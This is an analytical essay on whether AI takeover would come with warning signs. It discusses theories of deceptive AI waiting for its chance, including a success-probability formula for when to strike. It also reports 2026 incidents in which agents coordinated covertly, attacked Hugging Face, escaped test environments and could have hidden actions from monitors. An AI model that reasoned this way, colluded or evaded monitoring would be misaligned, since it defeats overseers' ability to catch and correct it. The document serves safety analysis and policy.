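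A critic in the comments on *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity* replied that companies fine-tune systems (train them further) for very different jobs, which could make their aims differ, and that people are built alike yet often fail to cooperate. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a very general system mostly determines which task it does, without changing what it ultimately cares about. He accepted that developers should be able to catch a system that deceives them but hides it badly. The critic counted such a discovery as a warning shot, but Hubinger had been thinking of failures that do harm.

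The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 found a way to communicate, which gives some support to Hubinger's view that similar systems can coordinate easily. But many of the agents did not join the attack, whereas he had expected either all or none to join. Identical copies of Mythos 5 also behaved differently from run to run in Anthropic's simulation.

All these agents were working on a task someone had given them. Copies waiting for an unmistakable chance to seize power might act more uniformly.

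### Would a dangerous system show itself early?

In 2020 Christiano expected many AI systems to fail on a large scale in ways that look malicious, and then to cover up their failures. AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. Such failures would be rare for any one system but would cause a scandal every so often.

Kokotajlo, who was thinking of failed attempts to take over the world, argued that only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too weak to frighten people from one too capable to fail. An AI within that range would probably realise this and wait. He thought the most plausible exception was an AI that gambled on a 1% chance of success because it had little to gain by waiting, and he gave something like this about a 5% chance. Someone else suggested another exception, an AI that seizes power without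 understanding that unplugging its own computer would stop it.

Christiano asked whether the same argument would apply to people. Almost nobody could take over a country, but many people do things that frighten others. The range is narrow only if nothing short of an attempted takeover counts as a warning.

Even for takeover attempts, progress could stall within a narrow range of ability. Companies might then run thousands of systems in that range for years, and a small chance of failure in each could make at least one warning likely.

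A more careful version of the argument, also from the comments on Hubinger's post, does not depend on the range being narrow. Taking over, deceiving people and judging whether a takeover would succeed are separate abilities. If a system develops the last two first, it will not make its first attempt until it is likely to succeed, even if all three abilities improve gradually.

*Preparing for a warning shot* points out that AI abilities are very uneven, which is a reason to doubt that they develop in this order. A system might be an expert hacker but misjudge another part of a takeover. Mythos 5 could break into real companies' systems while stating that they were simulated. This is modest evidence that skill at attacking can develop faster than good judgement. However, separate copies of the model judged the same evidence better, so it may have had the judgement and not used it.

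Whether a system would wait also depends on what it expects to happen to it. If all it cares about is eventually gaining power, it does better to try now when

p_now > s × p_later

where p_now and p_later are the chances that an attempt succeeds now or later, and s is the chance that the system, or a successor with the same aims, is still running by then. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance now and a 90% chance in three years. If developers keep replacing models with ones that have unrelated aims, s might be 2%. Waiting would then give a 1.8% chance of success, so the system should try now and would probably fail in public. If its successors are likely to share its aims, s might be 80%, and waiting would give a 72% chance.

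*Preparing for a warning shot* relies on the first case, since companies now retrain and replace models often. Hubinger would expect the second. Researchers don't yet know how similar the aims of successive models are, and that similarity matters more than how often companies replace the models.

The same reasoning applies to smaller crimes. An AI that tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money would probably be found out and shut down, so a patient AI would not take the money. But an AI might still take it if its goal were short-term, or if the money could buy protection, such as a copy of itself in another country. People embezzle despite the risk of prison, and there is no obvious reason every AI would be more patient.

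An AI could also look safe because its training rewards looking safe. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes a model that understands how people train it. While they are in control, it can earn the most reward by always deliberately appearing safe, while sometimes manipulating them where they won't notice. Its good record would then be weak evidence of how it would behave once people could no longer correct it.

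### What correction leaves behind

Christiano gave only a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems would be so united in wanting to take over that a failed attempt would be the only frightening thing people saw. He was more worried that people would gradually remove the other failures and be left with AI systems that were patient and treacherous.

Suppose a company's models have 1,000 faults, 900 that are easy to see and 100 that the models conceal. If testing removes 95% of the visible faults and 5% of the concealed ones, 45 visible and 95 concealed faults remain. The total has fallen by 86%, but the concealed share has risen from a tenth to about two thirds. The company is safer than before, but its remaining failures are a much worse guide to what could still go wrong, and they can make the danger look smaller than it is.

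Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. They contrast this with aviation, where investigators study every plane crash in detail and the American fatal accident rate is below one per 20 million flight hours. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the moon succeeded.

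Others in the debate use the aviation comparison to argue for learning from accidents as they happen. They say that real accidents reveal details that engineers could never work out in advance. Both sides agree that plane crashes made flying safer, but they disagree about whether anyone can investigate an AI failure well enough to make AI safer.

The supplement's complaint was largely fair when it appeared in August 2025. Anthropic's 2026 investigation was closer to a plane crash investigation, since it showed which conditions altered the models' behaviour. But it did not identify a failed part inside the model, the way NASA's engineers could with a spacecraft.

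Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers make it a top priority to catch and fix any misaligned models they build. That would help with the faults that testing now misses, provided the safeguards fail in different ways. If they all rely on what the model writes about itself, one convincing lie could get past all of them.

### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that even a long series of small failures may not teach developers enough to align a dangerously intelligent AI, which they must do correctly on the first attempt because a failure would kill everyone. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but some problems will not appear in those systems.

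One such problem is an AI that changes its behaviour to look aligned. Yudkowsky reasoned that if this appears about as early as the typical problem, around half of all the problems will first appear after it. Models have since lied and schemed in laboratory tests, so on his assumption about half the problems may still be unseen. This is only a guess, and he offered it as one for someone who knows nothing else. Developers could study later problems by deliberately producing them early, but they would have to foresee them first.

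In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) distinguishes the claim that there will be a first critical attempt from the claim that people can't learn enough before it. He points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical attempt, since they could not learn from being fatally poisoned. They drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar but less dangerous situations.

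In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that there is a first critical attempt, but expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky (2026) answers in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that people can learn a lot and still not learn enough. He gives the example of Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA lost three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had learned a lot from earlier probes, but they had not learned about this fault.

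The example shows that such failures happen, but not how often. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly criticizes the book for discussing accidents in spacecraft and reactors but not the many spacecraft and reactors that worked. A forecaster would need to count both failures and successes, and decide whether either technology is a good comparison for AI.

The supplement to the book compares testing an AI to making a co-worker called Bob the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse real power over a country. The test is poor because the townspeople can still stop him. The researcher who expected warnings replied that AI systems would get real power in stages, as if Bob first became the actual mayor and then ran a province. This makes the test much better, but the national government can still remove a mayor, so he faces a different choice from a dictator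 whom nobody can remove.

The two sides disagree mainly about how similar the last safe situation is to the first dangerous one. Gradual progress helps only if lessons from the safe situations still apply in the dangerous one, and they may apply even if one step is irreversible.

There may also be no single moment at which one AI could take over. Carlsmith considers cases in which a group of AI agents could take over by coordinating, or many agents could do so without coordinating, if enough of them grabbed power within days or over a longer period. The slow case would give the most warning. If one agent escaped onto servers in one country and another did the same elsewhere six months later, people would have time to deal with the first and look for more. But a war or other crisis could give many agents a reason to act at once.

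In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that a scheming AI is possible but that the most likely danger is a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. In such a world, small failures could be common without anyone recognising them.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

*Preparing for a warning shot*, published before the Hugging Face attack, argues that early writers on AI safety were too confident that no warning would come. Its reasons are that AI abilities are uneven, models are replaced often, milder signs of misalignment have already appeared, and progress may be slow or stall. It claims only that the chance of a high-profile warning is "non-trivial". Readers later commented that the Hugging Face attack was just the kind of event it had described.

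The incidents show that capable AI agents can fail publicly without causing a catastrophe. They also support Christiano's expectation of alarming failures that are not takeover attempts. But they only partly fit his description, because Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did.

These mistakes by Anthropic's models are much weaker evidence about whether an AI that aimed at takeover would reveal itself early, since the models showed no sign of such an aim. People who think a scheming AI would wait and people who think it would slip up can both accept that an AI without such a plan will make visible mistakes, so the mistakes do little to show which group is right.

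### Three ways it could go

People who disagree about whether a catastrophic AI failure would come with warning often have different small failures in mind. A catastrophe could be preceded by smaller failures of the same kind, by failures of a different kind, or by none.

| Before a takeover | What people would see | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| No small failures | Increasingly capable systems that all seem to behave well | Hardly anyone now, though Hubinger's 2020 argument comes close for deceptive systems |
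| Failures of a different kind | Misuse, accidents and recklessness, but no failed bids for lasting power | Yudkowsky and Soares, and Kokotajlo in 2020 |
| Failures of the same kind | Systems caught pursuing hidden aims, in attempts that grow as abilities do | The researcher who compared AI systems to promoted employees |

The 2026 incidents rule out the first outcome for AI in general. It could still hold just before a catastrophe, if developers had by then removed every failure they could see.

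Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clear AI disaster to come from a fairly weak system, since "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." For example, a terrorist might use an AI to design a disease. That would be a good reason to control access to such systems, but it would be little evidence about whether an AI might seize power by itself.

It can be hard to tell whether two failures are of the same kind, as it was with workplace injuries. Anthropic concluded that in the 2026 incidents its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing with their tasks. If a more capable AI removed human control because it reasoned in the same way, those incidents would be smaller failures of the same kind. They would be a different kind of failure if the danger comes from systems that plan secretly for years.

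One clear case would greatly reduce the uncertainty. If investigators caught an AI secretly trying to gain lasting power for an aim nobody had given it, and had good evidence that it was not playing a role, this would show that at least some such systems fail early. If other cases followed with more capable systems and larger attempts, there would be strong evidence that small failures give warning of large ones.

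Years without such a case would be harder to interpret, because there might be no systems with such aims, or the systems that have them might be hiding them. To tell which, researchers need to know how often their methods would find a hidden aim. They could train some models to have one, then have investigators look for it without knowing which models those are. Suppose the investigators find the aim in 90% of those models, and then find none in 100 independently trained ordinary models. By the 3/n rule, at most about 3% of ordinary models are likely to have one. If the investigators had found only 10% of the planted aims, the same result would put the limit at about 30%.

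Even that test could mislead, since an aim that developers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. As tools improve, researchers could also re-examine older models that once seemed safe. Finding hidden aims would show that such systems can wait without anyone noticing, and finding none would be some reassurance. But neither test can fully reproduce a real opportunity to take over.

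## Would governments and companies act on a warning from AI?

A clear warning from an AI failure will prevent nothing unless somebody acts on it. In 2026 a group of writers who want an immediate halt to progress in general AI set out eight conditions for a warning to lead to action. They think superintelligence would kill everyone, so they count a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action against that danger.

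For a warning event to lead governments and companies to act, it must be likely to happen at all and come early enough to leave time for a response. It must be visceral, so that people notice and remember it, and sudden, because people get used to gradual change. It must also be unexpected, since people who predicted an event have no reason to change their minds when it happens. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI caused it. It must cause a backlash against developing AI further, rather than calls for more AI as a defence. Finally, someone must have a suitable policy ready.

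A pandemic that a criminal started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped would be harder still. A cyberattack on a power company would be easier to attribute, but people have heard of many such attacks, and AI companies would offer their own products as the defence.

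The paper concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one. To produce that response, an event must meet eight conditions at once. If each had an independent 80% chance, an event would meet all eight only about 17% of the time. With five independent events, though, the chance that at least one would meet all eight is about 60%. Real events are not independent, because a warning that people ignore makes the next one less surprising. The advice not to wait is still sound for someone more optimistic, because people have to prepare a policy before the event that makes it popular.

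### COVID-19 and MERS

The writers use COVID-19 as their example of a disaster that drew a weak response. By their figures, it caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, but they say societies have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, plan vaccine distribution, monitor wastewater or kill airborne viruses in buildings with ultraviolet light.

Independent evidence mostly supports them. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up in 2018, concluded in 2023 that the world's capacity to handle a new pandemic was still inadequate. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. By the end of 2024, donors had pledged about $3 billion in total to the World Bank's new Pandemic Fund. The United States cancelled almost $500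 million of work on mRNA vaccines in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

Their judgement is too harsh on some points. American health officials began building a national system for monitoring wastewater in 2020. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, although they put off the details of how countries would share viruses and vaccines.

South Korea prepared well after a much smaller outbreak. In 2015 MERS, which is caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus, infected 186 people there and killed 38. Officials had a specific failure to fix and could fix it fairly easily. The government changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. This is one example, chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that the scale of a disaster matters less than one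 might expect.

### Would people recognise a warning?

One campaigner for a pause in AI development calls it a fantasy that small disasters will bring easy support. If an AI system running intensive-care equipment decided that its patients would be better off dead and killed several thousand, hospitals would at first blame power cuts or faulty updates, and some families would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have moved on. On this view, a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean, so campaigners have to explain the risk first.

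Another objection is that the failures of weak systems look harmless. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot ("Sydney") threatened some users. It had no way to carry out the threats, so people found them funny and turned them into memes. One critic compares the chatbot to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who already doubts the danger can take it as proof that they were right.

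Some people want AI developers to learn from accidents as aviation does, and they see an accident mainly as engineering evidence. For them, an accident that engineers could reproduce and use to test countermeasures would be useful even if it didn't change anyone's political views.

### What OpenAI did

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

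OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Its agents left the first note on what became their message board on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board. Their staff closed one of the routes that agents had been using and rebuilt a server, which happened to wipe the board, but they didn't find out why the agents were attacking the server. Tests then resumed, and by 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face, the agents had built another board.

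The investigation afterwards found that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI is therefore training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. It also found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

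OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how well the monitor would detect a new kind of attack, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to improve its monitoring.

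OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI later said it restarted that run on 28 August. The incident was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

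In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their test environments. They found several ways out, which the company says it closed.

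Outsiders had less say in when training resumed. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. But three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood still had not verified the fixes.

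The September escape also shows a limit of learning from the details of one accident. A model escaped by a different route less than four weeks after OpenAI published its investigation of the earlier accident.

### What governments did

The American government had begun to act before July. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed security officials in April. In early June, President Trump issued an order that invited companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Later that week the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a public version with safeguards, after Amazon found a way around those safeguards. It lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

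Those controls were binding, unlike most of what followed the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force | Connection with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act, on safety rules for the most capable models | Bill | Came from a draft of 4 June |
| 3 August | Letters to OpenAI from leaders of a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general | Demands for a briefing and for OpenAI to keep its data | Direct |
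| 29 September | White House accord with six technology companies | Voluntary | Unclear |
| By mid-October | Senator Markey's bill for an investigation board | Bill | Followed break-ins by AI agents |
| 16 October | Ten practices for handling AI incidents | Voluntary | Planned earlier, but probably influenced by it |
| 18 November | ROOT CAUSE Act, for a review board | Bill | One of several causes |

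The FRONTIER Act would do the most, requiring developers of the largest models to report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. But the main ideas were in a 269-page draft before Hugging Face, so they were not a response to it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that no part of the package had reached the House floor by 17 September. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models.

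The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, it leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called it morally binding, but no court could enforce it.

The October practices also have earlier origins. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces them to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Slides from that workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), already describe formal reports to a government body. The summer's incidents probably influenced the details. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to limit communication between agents to intended channels, the precaution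 that failed at OpenAI.

The November bill had other causes too. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it came amid a series of technology outages. The clearest effects of the attack on Hugging Face are therefore the letters, OpenAI's reforms, and Anthropic's search of its records, which uncovered incidents that nobody had noticed.

### How the attack scores on the eight conditions

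The attack met the first condition because it actually happened. It also largely met the conditions of suddenness and attribution, because OpenAI announced on a single day that its own models were responsible.

That announcement may explain why officials reacted more strongly than they had to earlier cases. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, but the details came from little-known security firms, and there was almost no political response. Mythos had escaped from a test environment by April, but Anthropic mentioned this deep in a 244-page document. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that people paid attention in July because the laboratories themselves stressed that the incidents mattered.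 Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to, whereas a person directed the Mexican attack and the Mythos escape had no obvious victim.

The attack on Hugging Face was less visceral, as it caused no shortages or blackouts. The writers who proposed the conditions point out that the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which led to petrol queues in the United States, made a much deeper impression than more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Platformer wrote that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the Hugging Face attack, but without comparable opinion polls from before and after July, there is little evidence of what the public thought of it.

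Safety researchers had predicted such an incident for years, but it surprised the attorneys general, who called it "unprecedented and alarming". Later incidents will probably surprise people less. Google and Meta have since disclosed break-ins by their own models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

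Reactions to OpenAI's disclosure were mixed. Some members of Congress called for new restrictions, including an AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls*). A week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue for releasing the company's latest model quickly (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted more open models without restrictions, because the safeguards on commercial models block a lot of legitimate security work. Others doubted OpenAI's motives, including the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who said the disclosure was mainly public relations (Straight Arrow, *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

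Policies were ready, but they covered reporting, outside review and containment, and would not halt development of more capable AI. Nobody yet knows whether the warning came early enough, because that depends on when dangerous systems arrive.

The response failed by the standard of people who want a halt. People who think good containment and honest reporting would be enough could reasonably call it a partial success. The two groups disagree about how dangerous AI is, and better evidence about the response wouldn't settle that. One case is also a poor test of the eight conditions, especially since the response they should help to predict already includes a backlash.

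### What AI reporting lacks

American airlines must report some incidents, such as fires in flight and failures of flight controls, even when nobody is hurt. By contrast, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October practices ask AI companies to meet their existing legal duties and then to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

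Some laws require companies to report AI incidents, but they focus mainly on incidents that cause serious harm. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI agent's escape that did no damage could fall outside both laws, even though it might be the most useful warning of a larger failure.

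People who report AI near misses also have less protection than pilots do. California's law protects some employees from retaliation if they warn of catastrophic risks. That helps someone accusing their employer, but does little for an engineer who has to admit accidentally leaving a test connected to the internet. Senator Edward Markey's bill would create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses in cybersecurity, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Companies need some reassurance too. OpenAI's disclosure brought demands from 15 attorneys general, and a company that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose.

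AI companies still largely investigate their own incidents, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. OpenAI brought in METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike, but critics think laboratories rely too much on a few small research groups. The board Markey proposes would be independent, with five members and the power to subpoena evidence. The board in the ROOT CAUSE Act would sit inside CISA and could not enforce its recommendations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

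A board can be useful without enforcement power, as the NTSB is, even though it cannot make rules for airlines. Where a board sits in government may matter more. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed every member of an earlier cyber review board in January 2025, while that board was investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

Companies would also have to share exposure data, such as how many runs their agents did and how many of those had internet access. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but nobody can turn that count into a rate without those figures. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain, so NIST could still ask for them.
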